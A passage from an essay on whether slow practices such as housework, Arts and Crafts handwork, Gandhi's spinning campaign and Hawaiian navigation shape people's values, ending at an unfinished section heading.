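Attitudes to wives' employment changed later and much further. In 1936 Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her; 18 percent approved and 72 percent disapproved. Approval reached 55 percent in 1969, 81 percent in 1998, and 88 percent in an October 2025 survey described in YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today*. Our World in Data's *What percentage of the US public approves of working wives* (2017) notes that the wording varied somewhat before 1972, but that can hardly explain a 70-point rise.

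People can accept wives working without thinking it ideal. In 1993 Gallup found that 43 percent of Americans still thought society generally did better when the man achieved things outside the home and the woman took care of the home. Slightly more women than men agreed.

Economists have suggested that people changed their minds by watching what happened when women worked. Fogli and Veldkamp, in *Nature or Nurture?*, argue that women learned how a mother's job affects her children by observing employed women who lived nearby. In 1940 only 6 percent of mothers with preschool children had jobs, so most women had almost nobody to observe and change came slowly. It sped up as more mothers took jobs. Fernández (2013), in *Cultural Change as Learning*, describes a similar process in which women gradually revised their beliefs about the long-run benefits of working over generations. Both accounts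 rest on models, but they fit Dewey's view that people test their values by acting on them. They also help explain why attitudes changed decades after the washing machine arrived.

Many other things changed in the same decades. Longer schooling qualified women for office work and the professions, and the contraceptive pill, on sale in the United States from 1960, made it easier for them to plan long training. Legal change began much earlier. Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi point out in *Women's Liberation, Household Revolution* that American states gave married women economic rights between 1850 and 1920, before most homes had any appliances. Those reforms ended much of husbands' control over their wives' property, so people were already revising their views of marriage while they still washed clothes by hand.

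Organised politics also mattered. *Why Women Won* (Goldin, 2023) lists 155 critical moments in the history of American women's rights since 1908, 45 percent of them between 1963 and 1973. Goldin traces them to the civil rights movement, women's associations, the belief that women's votes counted, the work of members of Congress and women's growing employment. If appliances helped wives into jobs, they contributed to the last of these, but they do not explain why the laws changed so quickly in that decade. Many women also opposed the new rights, in a movement Goldin considers a potent force even now, and not all of them would agree that values had improved.

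### Free time, or other work

The case suggests a general reply to the worry about losing slow practices. When machines free people from necessary work, those people can form values through whatever they do instead, as they once did through the work.

The history only partly supports the idea that household machines freed women to form new values. Until the 1960s, women had little more free time than before, and they spent most of the time the machines saved on keeping clothes cleaner and giving children closer attention. The change in values came later, with paid work, which gave women new experiences and gave their neighbours an example to observe. One person told Gallup in 1969 that a job adds "color, interest and satisfaction to a woman's life", apart from the money. In *The Quiet Revolution That Transformed Women's Employment, Education, and Family*, Goldin dates a further change to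 the late 1970s, when women's work began to affect their identity and how far ahead they planned.

Some of the jobs that women entered, such as medicine and law, were also slow practices. Schooler and colleagues found that even in ordinary jobs, people became more self-directed when their work left them room for judgement. So the new values may have come less from free time than from moving to work that taught more. That still counts against step 4, because the new jobs took over the role of the old work. But this depended on women having other work to go to, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will always find it once AI can do the new jobs too.

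### Chores and crafts

Defenders of slow practices might fairly reply that they never meant work like scrubbing sheets, but they would then need to explain how it differs from a craft.

The difference between craft and housework can't be that craftsmen chose their work and housewives did not. Radcliffe's parents put him to textile work as a small child. The farmers in Ningxia did not choose their crop either, yet growing it seems to have changed them. MacIntyre's young chess player starts playing for candy but may come to love the game itself. A girl whose mother made her learn to sew could come to love good sewing in the same way.

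Another possible difference is that crafts have standards that other people admire. This excludes carrying water, which nobody gets much better at after the first month, but it includes much of housework. Quilters made bedding that their families needed, often in company, and judged one another's patterns and stitches. County fairs gave prizes for quilts, bread and preserves. Neighbours even drew conclusions about people from the washing they hung out. Cooking and needlework were tiring, compulsory and repetitive, but they also took years to learn.

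Women gave up much of this skilled work along with the drudgery. Cowan calls home canning "a lost art" by the mid-1920s. In Muncie, Indiana, businessmen's wives said their mothers had spent most of the summer and autumn canning, while they made only an occasional jelly or batch of tomatoes. Women's magazines printed far fewer sewing patterns and more articles about what shops sold. If MacIntyre is right about internal goods, fewer people could then tell excellent preserves from adequate ones. So real practices were lost, and most of the women concerned seem to have thought the loss worth it.

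Some of the slow work survived, because machines also let people keep the parts they enjoyed. Cowan's housewives of the 1920s still stitched curtains by hand, and by the 1970s some Americans were learning to bake bread again, hoping to bring their families closer. A woman who bakes because she likes baking can stop when it no longer seems worth doing, and she can decide for herself what a good loaf is. Her grandmother had much less freedom to do either. That freedom, which Dewey's archers lacked, may matter more to what people learn from their work than whether they chose it at the start.

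## The Arts and Crafts movement: a revival that failed as a trade and spread as a set of ideals

The art critic John Ruskin thought factories had taken from Victorian workers something close to the home baker's freedom to decide what makes a good loaf. He argued this in "The Nature of Gothic" (1853), a chapter of his book on Venetian architecture. From the 1880s, the designers and makers of the Arts and Crafts movement acted on his argument by trying to revive handwork. One of their boldest experiments lasted less than twenty years as a business, but their ideals reached art schools, conservation societies and socialist politics.

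### Dividing the worker

Ruskin took the uneven, sometimes clumsy carvings on medieval churches as a sign that the carvers had been free to invent. He argued that an employer who insists on perfect regularity has to stop workers inventing, and so turns them into tools. In *A Man or a Tool*, he wrote that once a worker tries to think, "the engine-turned precision is lost at once". The work then contains mistakes, but it also shows the person who made it. He wrote of the division of labour, "It is not, truly speaking, the labour that is divided; but the men".

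Ruskin thought this damaged people's values as well as their minds. Someone who makes the heads of pins all day gets no pleasure from the work, and so comes to see money as the only source of pleasure. In MacIntyre's terms, the work has lost its internal goods and kept only the external ones. Separating thinkers from workers also spoiled relations between the classes, with "the one envying, the other despising, his brother" (*The Nature of Gothic*, reproduced by Lancaster University). Ruskin also restated the qualities of Gothic buildings as traits of their builders. In *Selections From the Works of John Ruskin*, for example, a building's variety becomes the builder's love of change, and its abundance of ornament becomes generosity.

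Ruskin also asked buyers to refuse unnecessary goods that took no invention to make, such as glass beads, and not to demand an exact finish for its own sake. People who had never practised a craft could follow these rules, so his ideal could spread beyond the workshop in the way step 2 requires.

Ruskin's argument doesn't depend on long training. His carver needs permission to invent more than he needs seven years of practice, so the idea is close to Kohn and Schooler's occupational self-direction. Their surveys of American workers are better evidence for Ruskin's claim than the churches are, because a rough carving shows that nobody insisted on a smooth one but doesn't show what the carver cared about.

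William Morris, a designer who taught himself to dye and weave, based his case for craft mainly on pleasure. In *Hopes and Fears for Art*, he argued that decoration should give people pleasure both in the things they have to use and in the things they have to make. Without it, he wrote, work would be "mere endurance, mere wearing away of body and mind". In an 1892 preface to Ruskin's chapter, Morris credited Ruskin with bringing the idea of pleasure in work to the attention of English speakers. He added that Robert Owen, whose followers helped found the Rochdale shop, had already shown how companionship could make labour bearable.

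The two men drew different political conclusions from the same premise. Ruskin believed in rank and wanted better masters. Morris decided that most work could not be pleasant while employers competed for profit, and he became a revolutionary socialist.

Neither Ruskin nor Morris first reached the ideal through a craft. Ruskin was a critic, and Morris read him while still a student, before learning any trade. The anonymous cotton spinner who complained about factory work in 1818 had done the work himself, but he was describing what the mill denied him. The movement's best-known value seems to have come mostly from seeing what other work lacked, although years at the loom and dye vat may well have made Morris hold it more firmly.

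### Ashbee's Guild of Handicraft

Charles Robert Ashbee, a young architect, read Ruskin with a class at Toynbee Hall, a centre in the East End of London where university graduates taught local people. The class began with three pupils, according to *A Visit to Essex House*, an 1898 magazine article. It grew to about thirty men and boys, who took up design and then wanted to make things for a living. On 23 June 1888 they opened the Guild and School of Handicraft on the top floor of a Whitechapel warehouse. A year later the Guild had eight members and the School about seventy pupils.

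*Early Craft Education and the Endeavour of C.R. Ashbee* (The Lutterworth Press, 2005) gives the fullest account of the School. Ashbee planned for the Guild to support itself by selling high-quality furniture, metalwork and other goods. The School would train new members, and others would leave to found their own guilds, until a network of guilds had transformed society. Guildsmen spent up to half their working week teaching. But many of their pupils were amateurs, and by 1892 another 80 were teachers who needed a certificate in manual training. None of them founded a guild. Several guildsmen spread the movement's ideas by leaving to run technical institutes or teach for county councils, but Ashbee admitted that leaving "has meant in almost every case abandoning the craft".

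The School closed in 1895. Ashbee blamed the London County Council, which he accused of breaking its word. The council had set up its own technical classes for nominal fees, and a private school could not compete with them.

The Guild did better without it, gaining members and making a small profit. According to Queen's University's *The Essex House Press continued*, the members voted by a clear majority in 1902 to move to Chipping Campden, a decayed wool town in the Cotswolds. About 150 people moved, raising the local population by a tenth, according to an online exhibition by King's College, Cambridge. They took over an old silk mill, and Ashbee built a swimming pool, started a craft school and put on Elizabethan plays.

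Alec Miller, a carver, remembered "an entrancing and wholly new kind of life", as quoted in Resurgence's *Exquisite Craft*. His account is good evidence that the Guild changed what he cared about, but poor evidence that the craft itself did, because he found it hard to separate the absorbing work from the beauty of the Cotswolds, the widening intellectual life and the sense of a common aim.

The Guild only partly ended the split between thinkers and workers. Ashbee designed most of its products himself. *Arts and Crafts*, another magazine article from the period, reports that the metalworkers learned to design with little difficulty, while Ashbee thought a cabinet-maker needed seven years of systematic practice to become competent. Some workers never became full members. In *Women Bookbinders*, Nuttall found from Ashbee's list that these included all four people in the bindery.

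### Why it failed, and why Morris was cool

Sales began to fall in about 1904, according to *C.R. Ashbee and the Guild*, a page by the local museum, Court Barn. The Guild lost money from 1905, including £1,994 in 1906. King's College dates the Guild's liquidation to the autumn of 1907, and the museum dates it to 1908. Most of the guildsmen went back to London. Others stayed, working under their own names in a looser trust, and held their last meeting in January 1919.

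The Victorian Web lists several causes of the Guild's failure. Liberty and Company, a London shop, sold cheaper versions of the Guild's designs. Customers had developed a taste for antiques, many of them machine-made fakes. The move had been expensive, and so was sending goods back to London. Ashbee concluded that a large workshop could not prosper in the country, but his biographer, Alan Crawford, thinks Ashbee moved too many people at once. Later events favour Crawford's view, because the Hart family went on working as silversmiths in the same mill, and The Peartree Collection's *Charles Ashbee and the Guild of Handicrafts Metalwork* reports that their firm is still there.

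Morris died in 1896, before the move, and had not thought much of the Guild. Queen's University's *The Essex House Press* attributes this to Ashbee's milder plan of reform, which centred on the workshop and allowed some machinery. Ashbee expected craftsmen to change society gradually from within their trades, while Morris wanted a revolution. The Guild's end partly supports Morris, since well-run workshops still had to sell in a market where Liberty could copy their work. But Morris's own firm sold to the same kind of customer and stayed in business, so competition did not make failure certain.

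One failure does not show that craft businesses in general failed. *Between Art and Commerce*, a study of women who owned such businesses, points out that historians have concentrated on a small group of elite men. A fair count of successes would have to include the smaller firms these women ran.

### What outlived the workshops

The link to design teaching is the best documented, because the same people can be traced from the movement into the schools. In the early 1880s the government's art schools taught design almost entirely on paper. The headmaster at Nottingham complained that examiners had taken a student's design for a hand-made flounce to be a design for a machine-made lace curtain. From about 1885 Walter Crane, a leading member of the Art Workers' Guild, demonstrated plasterwork, stencilling and beaten metal at the national school in South Kensington, and in 1898 he became its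 principal. Ashbee's friend W. R. Lethaby, also a member of the Art Workers' Guild, ran the Central School of Arts and Crafts, which the London County Council opened in 1896.

Alexander Fisher, a student at South Kensington, took up enamelling after seeing a demonstration there. Eighteen years later, a magazine reported that nearly all the enamellers in the country had been his pupils. This revived craft did gain successors, through public classes rather than a self-supporting guild. The Central School opened a year after Ashbee's school closed, but that does not prove Lethaby copied it.

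The movement's members also protected old buildings. Morris helped found the Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings in 1877. After a seventeenth-century manor house near the Guild was demolished, Ashbee set up a committee in 1894 to record London's historic buildings. He joined the council of the National Trust two years later. These institutional links between the movement and preservation are real, but King's College notes that Ashbee had been interested in old architecture since his student days. The Guild may have given him colleagues and a reason to act without being the source of his concern for old buildings.

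In politics, the evidence shows that craftworkers and socialists worked together. Crane (1911) published an essay on socialism as an inspiration for art, and recalled that Ramsay MacDonald, later the first Labour prime minister, had been his chief supporter in a debate on modern life and the sense of beauty. A socialist newspaper, the *Clarion*, organised amateur craftworkers into a guild that first exhibited in 1901, according to *Guild of Handicraft*, a directory of such groups. This shows that socialists took an interest in craft, but not that craft changed what the Labour Party did. Ruskin's influence on Gandhi had larger political results.

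According to the same directory, a Scottish guild founded in 1898 modelled itself on Ashbee's, and the 1898 magazine article mentions imitators in Birmingham and Newlyn. The Art Workers' Guild still exists. Its historian, Gavin Stamp, calls it "a sort of club", whose members share a general attitude to quality but no single philosophy.

Other similarities are weaker evidence. In *Are universities abandoning our most important craft skills?* (Landin, 2026), the head of the Goldsmiths' Company describes buyers who would rather own fewer things and know that the makers worked under ethical conditions. Ruskin would have approved, but those buyers may have learned this preference from campaigns about sweatshops, without having heard of him.

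### Luxury, display and an imagined Middle Ages

The movement's goods were expensive because well-paid people made them slowly, so hardly anyone who worked in a factory could buy them. Morris himself is said to have complained, while decorating a rich man's house, of spending his life "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich". Fiona MacCarthy, who wrote a history of the Guild's years in Campden, thinks such workshops depended on the whims of the rich for their existence, however democratic their outlook.

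Some members tried to avoid this. *The Handicraft Guilds and the Craft Revival* summarises the architect A. H. Mackmurdo's list of aims for the first Arts and Crafts exhibition in 1888. They included making beautiful things for the homes of "simple and gentle folk" and steering industry towards decoration that machines could produce well. Cheaper machine-made goods could reach more homes, but they would not give factory workers the pleasure in their work that Ruskin and Morris had asked for. Morris answered that good work for everyone would have to wait for a more equal society, which no workshop could bring about.

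The economist Thorstein Veblen was harsher. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he argued that people admire costly things partly because they show that the owner can afford waste. A hand-wrought silver spoon costing ten or twenty dollars is no more useful than an aluminium one costing ten or twenty cents. Veblen guessed that an owner who discovered that the silver spoon was a machine-made imitation would lose 80 or 90 percent of the pleasure of owning it. Once machines could make smooth, regular goods cheaply, small irregularities became the sign that something was expensive. Veblen accused Ruskin and Morris by name of an "exaltation of the defective".

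Veblen's spoon example doesn't distinguish snobbery from concern for the maker, because a follower of Ruskin would also be disappointed to learn that no silversmith had enjoyed making the spoon. A better test would offer buyers two hand-made spoons that look alike and cost the same, one from a workshop like the Guild and one from a workshop where a foreman dictates every stroke. A buyer who preferred the first would show concern for the maker, since no guest could see the difference.

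The Guild's sales offer a rough version of this test. Many customers were content with Liberty's copies, so they had probably adopted the style but not the belief about work that lay behind it. A simple love of expense doesn't explain their choice either, because they bought the cheaper version.

The movement's account of medieval guilds was also doubtful. Ashbee wanted his institution to be as close to a medieval guild as possible. But *Guilds Of Handicrafts*, an article from the period, points out that the old guilds were more or less associations of masters, who admitted an ordinary craftsman only after many years' service, if at all, while the new ones were associations of craftsmen who helped one another. A co-operative workshop may be a good idea even without a medieval precedent. But Ashbee also claimed that medieval tradition proved ordinary people had a great neglected power to create,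 and that argument depends on the history being right.

### Who will teach the next makers

Heritage Crafts, a British charity, publishes a Red List of crafts modelled on the lists of endangered species. The charity's *Categories of risk* defines a craft as viable if enough people practise it to pass the skills to the next generation. Endangered crafts still have enough people but face serious doubts about their future, and critically endangered ones are at serious risk of dying out. A craft is extinct if nobody in the UK still practises it, though the list includes only those lost within the past generation, which leaves out most of the trades that Victorian machines ended. The categories have no fixed thresholds, but the first edition, *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Bertram, 2017), suggested that a craft with fewer than five practitioners would probably be critically endangered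 and one with more than a hundred would probably be viable.

The latest edition, from May 2025, covers 285 crafts. Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* classes 72 as critically endangered, 93 as endangered and 115 as viable. The other five are extinct: gold beating and the making of hand-stitched cricket balls, lacrosse sticks, papermakers' moulds and mouth-blown sheet glass.

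The Red List of Endangered Crafts had 62 critically endangered crafts in 2023, according to IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025). The list covered 259 crafts then and covers more now, so the critically endangered share has risen only from 24 to 25 percent. The researchers have also changed how they define a craft, and Crafts Council's *Cultural values* warns that a new entry need not mean a sudden decline.

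The evidence on training is more worrying. Heritage Crafts' *The Red List of Endangered Crafts* reports that many skills belong to people who have been "unable to make provision to pass them on". Bertram found that teaching a trainee could cost a maker too much, and that in some crafts the youngest known practitioner was over fifty. The 2025 edition of the Red List again lists a lack of structured training, rising costs and weak markets as problems.

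Art schools, which took over much of this teaching in the 1890s, are now dropping some of it. Landin reports that Edinburgh College of Art is ending its undergraduate degrees in textiles, performance costume, and jewellery and silversmithing during a financial crisis at its university. Classroom subjects such as art theory need less space and fewer staff than workshops. Yet global demand for hand-made goods is rising, and Haystack Mountain, an independent craft school in Maine, has more applicants than places.

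Lost crafts sometimes return. The 2017 list classed sieve and riddle making as extinct, but two new makers have since revived it, according to NSEAD's *Craft skills*. No craft became extinct between the list's 2023 and 2025 editions, and a glassblower is working to bring back mouth-blown sheet glass.

Daniel Carpenter, who directs Heritage Crafts, is less hopeful. In an article republished by Magzter, he says that new crafts used to replace those that died out, but the present losses are "like an extinction-level event". The Red List cannot show whether this replacement has stopped, because it includes only crafts practised for at least two generations. A craft that began twenty years ago would not appear on it.

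## Gandhi's spinning campaign and Tagore's objection

Mohandas Gandhi learned from Ruskin, who wanted workers to have room to invent, but the handwork Gandhi promoted left very little room for invention. In the 1920s he urged Indians of every class, including lawyers, doctors, poets and farmers, to spin cotton yarn on a charkha, or spinning wheel, for half an hour a day. For about nine months, members of the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, had to pay their subscription in yarn. The poet Rabindranath Tagore replied that such work could not teach people what self-rule required. The two men were arguing about step 1, whether taking part in a practice gives people new values.

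### What spinning was supposed to teach

Gandhi's campaign revived hand-spinning. Hai (2024), in *Adjusting to Obsolescence*, reports that Indian hand-spinners needed 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, while British machines eventually needed only 135. In 1917 Gandhi met Gangabehn Majmudar, a widow who found him spinners in the town of Vijapur. According to ThePrint, many households there still had spinning wheels but had long ago put them in the loft as useless lumber. They promised to start spinning again if somebody would buy the yarn.

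Gandhi thought farming alone could not support India's villagers, so he asked the poor to spin for extra income. He asked people who did not need the money to spin as a sacrifice, and to wear khadi (also called khaddar), Indian cloth spun and woven by hand.

Gandhi connected spinning with several values, including equality. He argued that prince and peasant both need clothes, so both should help make them, and that an educated person who did so would understand the poor better. Another value was self-reliance, since a village could make its own cloth as it grew its own corn. Spinning an even thread every day also took discipline. The link with non-violence was less direct. The India Forum's *Lessons of Khadi from a Century Ago* (2025) explains that Gandhi thought there could be no peace without justice, and he expected people who clothed themselves to have less need to exploit anyone else.

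Of these values, equality and discipline were supposed to come from doing the work, while self-reliance and non-violence would come mostly from a change in who made India's cloth. That change could happen even if spinning had no effect on the spinner's character.

### Nine months of yarn

In December 1924 Gandhi told the Congress session at Belgaum that he was convinced swaraj, or self-rule, could not come until tens of millions of people took up the charkha, or spinning wheel. The speech is in *Gandhiji on Khadi*, a collection of his statements. Congress replaced its yearly subscription of four annas, a quarter of a rupee, with 24,000 yards of hand-spun yarn, due at 2,000 yards a month. At 20 count, a fairly ordinary thickness with 16,800 yards to the pound, a year's quota would weigh less than a pound and a half, so the rule was more a test of commitment than a way of clothing India.

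According to the annual report of the Indian National Congress (1925), its provinces enrolled at most 18,339 members, or about one in every 18,000 people, using Tagore's figure of 330 million for the country's population. This total adds together each province's best month, so it is too high for any single month. On 22 September 1925 the Congress's national committee dropped the rule. Members could pay four annas again, or send 2,000 yards of their own yarn a year, a twelfth of the old quota.

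Some of these members had not spun. The agreement behind the rule let members delegate their spinning, according to a December 1924 Auckland Star report in the Papers Past newspaper archive. Many other people, including paid villagers and schoolchildren, spun without joining the Congress. The membership rolls are therefore a poor guide to how many Indians spun, and they don't record how spinning affected anyone's values.

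The annual report blamed provincial committees for failing to make proper arrangements, but there was also open opposition. In May 1925 one provincial congress called the requirement "most absurd", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Gandhi Rebuffed* (1925). The article added that the masses still welcomed Gandhi affectionately while the educated classes had abandoned him. When the full Congress met that December, it kept a rule that only members who wore khadi at political functions could vote. Hasrat Mohani, a delegate who believed in khadi, objected that this was coercion and asked whether the Congress would also take the vote away from people who ate meat.

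The Congress gave no national total for khadi production. Bihar more than doubled its output in 1925, and Tamil Nadu, whose khadi board the report singled out for praise, made khadi worth 705,788 rupees. Indian mills made cloth worth about 290 million rupees in six months, according to C. V. Venkataramana Iyengar, a mill owner who spoke in favour of khadi at the December session. He had come to support khadi after touring a part of Coimbatore district where the rains had failed for three years. Spinning mattered to women there as a source of wages, since they could earn about three annas a day by spinning for relief workers, compared with two annas from the government's famine relief.

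### Tagore's objection

Tagore published *The Cult of the Charkha* in September 1925. Indian History Collective's *Great Debates Tagore vs Gandhi 1925 1926* reproduces it with a second essay and Gandhi's replies. Under the ornament, his argument has four premises:

1. Work can shape the mind, but only if it keeps making "constant suggestions to our intellect" and does not merely command the muscles.
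2. Spinning is repetition, and Gandhi's followers would be doing it largely out of obedience to him. Work of that kind dulls the mind.
3. Millions of people making the same movement are uniform, but this does not unite them.
4. Self-rule requires people who can think for themselves and co-operate.

It follows that spinning cannot be the main training for self-rule, however much yarn it produces.

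Tagore's example for the first premise was clerical work. A clerk who does the same thing every day gets quicker at it, but his mind goes round a narrow track like a bullock turning a mill. His main evidence for the second was caste. For centuries, he wrote, Indians had been born into trades they believed it was sinful to leave. He argued that this made their limbs skilled but killed their minds, so when someone finally asked them to think, they asked for orders.

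Tagore's objection challenges anyone who thinks old crafts teach good values, because India's hereditary weavers and potters had the long training and inherited standards that such people admire. But Tagore offered no testimony from weavers or potters, and he probably underrated them, since a potter whose clay keeps cracking has to work out why. His objection is more convincing as a complaint about people who are not free to choose or leave their work than as one about craft itself.

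Tagore addressed the third premise with an example from history. India had plenty of home-spun thread when its Hindu kingdoms fell to Mughal and Pathan invaders, but the thread had not united them. In the second essay, which *The Mahatma and The Poet* lists as *Striving for Swaraj*, he compared the spinner to a silkworm, whose activity is centred on itself. He argued that someone trying to drive an epidemic out of a village has to think about the whole village, even when working alone, while a spinner has no need to think about the neighbours.

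Tagore also anticipated the reply that nationalists who spun did come to care about the country. He wrote that they might dream of a better India while they spun, but "the origin of their dream is elsewhere". The people willing to spin 2,000 yards a month for the Congress were presumably its most committed members already, so their devotion is weak evidence that spinning makes people devoted. The same problem arises with the guitarists, who may have loved music before they began to practise.

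Tagore also feared that the campaign would teach people bad values. Some Hindus already treated water as polluted if a Muslim had drawn it from their well. If they came to see foreign cloth as impure too, he thought, they might turn violently on the people who wore it. The voting rule was a mild step in this direction, since it made people's standing in the Congress depend on what they wore.

Tagore, who defended neither idleness nor foreign rule, wanted villagers to build up their own food supply, health and education through co-operation. This principle had worked in the Rochdale shop, and he had come across it in accounts of Irish farming. He also welcomed machines much more than Gandhi did. He thought the wheel was a great invention because it moved burdens from people to matter, and he saw no reason to stop at the first spinning wheel when science had found better ones.

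### Gandhi's answer

Gandhi replied in his weekly, *Young India*, on 5 November 1925. In the article, available as Mani Bhavan's *The Poet And The Charkha* (1925), he complained that Tagore had got his idea of the movement from "table talk". Gandhi said he had asked nobody to abandon a calling, only to "adorn it" with thirty minutes of spinning a day. He argued that even Tagore's poetry would gain, because it would express the wants of the poor more forcibly.

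Gandhi was right about the amount of spinning, and half an hour of dull work a day is unlikely to ruin anyone's mind. But he did attach great importance to it, as Tagore said. Gandhi had told the Belgaum session that self-rule could not come without the charkha.

Gandhi answered the objection about uniformity by arguing that people with different occupations also need one in common. He said that most of humanity had farmed and, until recently, most had spun, and that sharing this labour would make Indians aware of interests they already shared. He replied to the charge that spinning dulls the mind by saying that idleness dulls it more. If one man with a machine could plough the whole of India, he argued, millions would have nothing to do and would "become dunces". He accepted that machinery would remain and welcomed improvements to the cottage wheel, but he called it criminal to introduce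 power-driven spindles unless farmers first had other work to do at home.

In his reply, Gandhi claimed that where people had taken up spinning together, an organiser could go on to fight malaria, improve sanitation, settle disputes and breed better cattle. He did not claim that turning the wheel itself taught co-operation. He said such work was already under way wherever charkha work was well established, but he gave no figures. In a postscript a few months later, in March 1926, he cited the Abhoy Ashram, a community in Bengal that promoted khadi. It also ran a dispensary open to people of every religion and a school for untouchable children, and Tagore had visited and spoken warmly of its work.

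This comes close to conceding Tagore's point. A dispensary and a school are the kind of work Tagore recommended, and an ashram without spinning wheels could have run both. Gandhi may still have been right that spinning was a good way to start, because it was cheap, almost anybody could do it, and it gave people who rarely met a reason to gather. On that view, spinning was valuable because it brought people together, not because of the thread they made.

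Gandhi had less to say about obedience. In *A Great Sentinel* (1921), an earlier reply to Tagore that Mani Bhavan also reproduces, he welcomed Tagore's warning against accepting anything blindly out of fear or hope. Three years later he persuaded the Congress to make spinning compulsory for its members. The India Forum reports that by 1944 he had concluded that the Congress had never really wanted the charkha and tolerated it "simply for my sake".

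### Did textile work make nationalists?

No study in this debate compares people who spun with similar people who did not. The closest quantitative evidence concerns displaced weavers, and it comes from before Gandhi's campaign. In 1905 the Swadeshi movement urged Indians to boycott machine-made British cloth, and Hai examined which towns held events supporting the movement.

As railways spread between 1855 and 1900, they gave inland towns access to world markets, which created work in export farming. Hai found that towns where access rose by one standard deviation more were about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a Swadeshi event, which is 57 percent above the average rate. This is the reverse of the usual expectation that workers who have found new jobs lose interest in protecting the old ones. Because railways did not reach towns at random, Hai adjusted for how likely each town was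 to get a connection by working out what access it would have had if the lines had opened at other times.

In Hai's explanation, weavers and other artisans moved to the connected regions, found work on the land and earned more, but still resented losing their trade. There they met educated townspeople who turned the resentment into a case against British free trade. If this is right, it fits the second reading of the Lancashire case, in which people draw on what a craft has left them. The weavers remained attached to weaving after they stopped, and needed some money and allies before they could act on that attachment. But the data are about towns, and nobody recorded what individual weavers thought.

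Bhavnani and Jha (2018), in *Forging a Non-Violent Mass Movement*, explain the later movement through trade and organisation. Districts whose exports fell moderately in value between 1923 and 1931 supported the Congress more in 1937 and 1946 than districts whose exports gained value or lost the most. The Congress also promoted people who had made public sacrifices, such as resigning a government post or going to prison. Bhavnani and Jha treat these sacrifices as a way of selecting leaders who were already committed. The yarn rule could also have selected members who were already committed, without changing them.

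Their evidence on non-violence also casts some doubt on Gandhi's hopes. On 9 August 1942 the British arrested about 60,000 Congress organisers, and protests that had been peaceful the day before turned violent. The change was smaller in districts with more local Congress organisations. Peaceful protest apparently depended more on the presence of organisers than on habits the protesters had internalised. But most of the protesters had probably never spun regularly, so this is not a fair test of how spinning affected those who did.

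### Skill, repetition and judgement

Tagore's first premise suggests a distinction between slow practices that require the worker to keep making decisions and those that require only repeating the same movement. Repetitive work can also take skill. Iyengar met women in Coimbatore who could spin fine yarn in the dark, which must have taken years to learn. But the aim of their work was fixed, and each good yard was like the last. Someone who weaves a sari with a patterned border may have to choose colours, plan the design and judge whether a mistake is worth undoing. Kohn and Schooler's findings on self-direction at work support Tagore's premise.

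Still, Tagore went too far if he meant that repetitive work teaches nothing. Planting rice is repetitive too, but it made the farmers of Ningxia depend on one another, and that seems to have shaped their values. A Congress member spinning alone at home to meet a quota had no decisions to make and no one to rely on, so the yarn rule was one of the least promising ways to carry out Gandhi's idea.

The distinction also helps to explain why Indian hand-weaving lasted much better than hand-spinning, which British machines largely destroyed. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy argues that the cheap machine-made yarn that ruined spinners helped weavers by lowering the cost of their main material. Weavers also kept customers whom the mills could not serve profitably, because Indian buyers wanted different borders, patterns and fine threads depending on their region and community. The historian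 Douglas Haynes has described small workshops in western India that could make as few as two saris of one design. India's most recent handloom census, for 2019–20, counted about 3.5 million weavers and other handloom workers.

Khadi has needed more help because its yarn is spun by hand as well as woven by hand. In the 1930s Gandhi pressed the spinners' association he had founded to pay better wages. The price of khadi rose, sales fell and textile mills sold imitations, much as Liberty had undercut Ashbee's Guild. After independence the state took over promoting khadi, which The India Forum calls ironic because, in its view, that state was hostile to Gandhi's ideal of local self-reliance. Many Indians had worn khadi to show they wanted freedom, without accepting the economic ideas behind it.

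Handloom weavers do not necessarily exercise judgement either. A weaver who copies a merchant's design for a piece rate may have little more to decide than a spinner, and a count of workers does not show how many weavers design the cloth they make.

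## Hawaiian ocean navigation: a lost practice recovered from one living teacher

In the 1970s, some Hawaiians wanted to sail to Tahiti as their ancestors had, but they had no ocean-going canoe, no plans for one, and nobody who could navigate without instruments. They had much less to work with than Gandhi's campaign did in Vijapur, where households still had spinning wheels in the loft and people willing to use them. The Hawaiians recovered the practice because a man from an island thousands of miles away agreed to teach them.

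### How Hawaiʻi lost its navigators

Nainoa Thompson (2016) says in *E Ho‘i Mau* that nobody had sailed a canoe from Hawaiʻi to Tahiti for 600 years before the revival he helped to lead. If so, the longest voyages stopped well before Europeans arrived. Cultural Survival's *The Art of Navigation* dates the end of Hawaiian navigation to the nineteenth century. Both could be right if people kept navigating shorter distances after the long voyages ended.

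Better ships explain only part of the loss of Hawaiian navigation. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia, navigation declined across the Pacific because European ships replaced canoes and some colonial governments restricted travel between their territories. In Hawaiʻi, introduced diseases also killed most of the people who might have learned it, and by Thompson's figures only about one in 34 survived. Schools later punished children for speaking Hawaiian. Teachers beat Thompson's grandmother with sticks, and she chose not to teach her own children the language.

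By 1957 the historian Andrew Sharp had argued that Polynesian canoes swamped and broke too easily for their crews to have ever made voyages of more than about 300 miles, far less than the roughly 2,500 miles between Tahiti and Hawaiʻi.

### A canoe without a navigator

In 1973 a group of Native Hawaiians and the anthropologist Ben Finney founded the Polynesian Voyaging Society, partly to test such claims. They built Hōkūleʻa, a double-hulled canoe about 60 feet long, from fibreglass and plywood. Thompson recalls that they did not know how their ancestors had designed the hulls, made the sails or fed their crews.

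The artist Herb Kawainui Kāne, who had the idea for the canoe, first hoped that Tevake would guide it. Tevake, an old man from the Santa Cruz Islands, was known as the last deep-sea Polynesian navigator. When asked, he said only, "We'll see." About six months later, his granddaughter wrote that he had said goodbye to his family, sailed off alone and not come back.

The society then heard of Mau Piailug, who came from Satawal, a tiny island in Micronesia, and was working on a research ship in Honolulu. Thompson says he was the youngest of six great master navigators. According to Maui News' *Hōkūleʻa* (2026), the canoe left Honolua Bay on Maui on 1 May 1976. It carried 17 people, and Piailug navigated it to Tahiti in 31 days. An estimated 17,000 people came to the harbour to meet it. The voyage refuted Sharp's claim about what such canoes could do, but it could not show how often people had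 made such voyages.

Some of the crew wanted the voyage to restore Hawaiian culture, and others wanted it to be a scientific experiment. When they reached Tahiti, the Hawaiians still could not navigate. Piailug was so unhappy with the crew's behaviour that he left Tahiti almost at once and told the Hawaiians not to come looking for him.

### What a navigator has to learn

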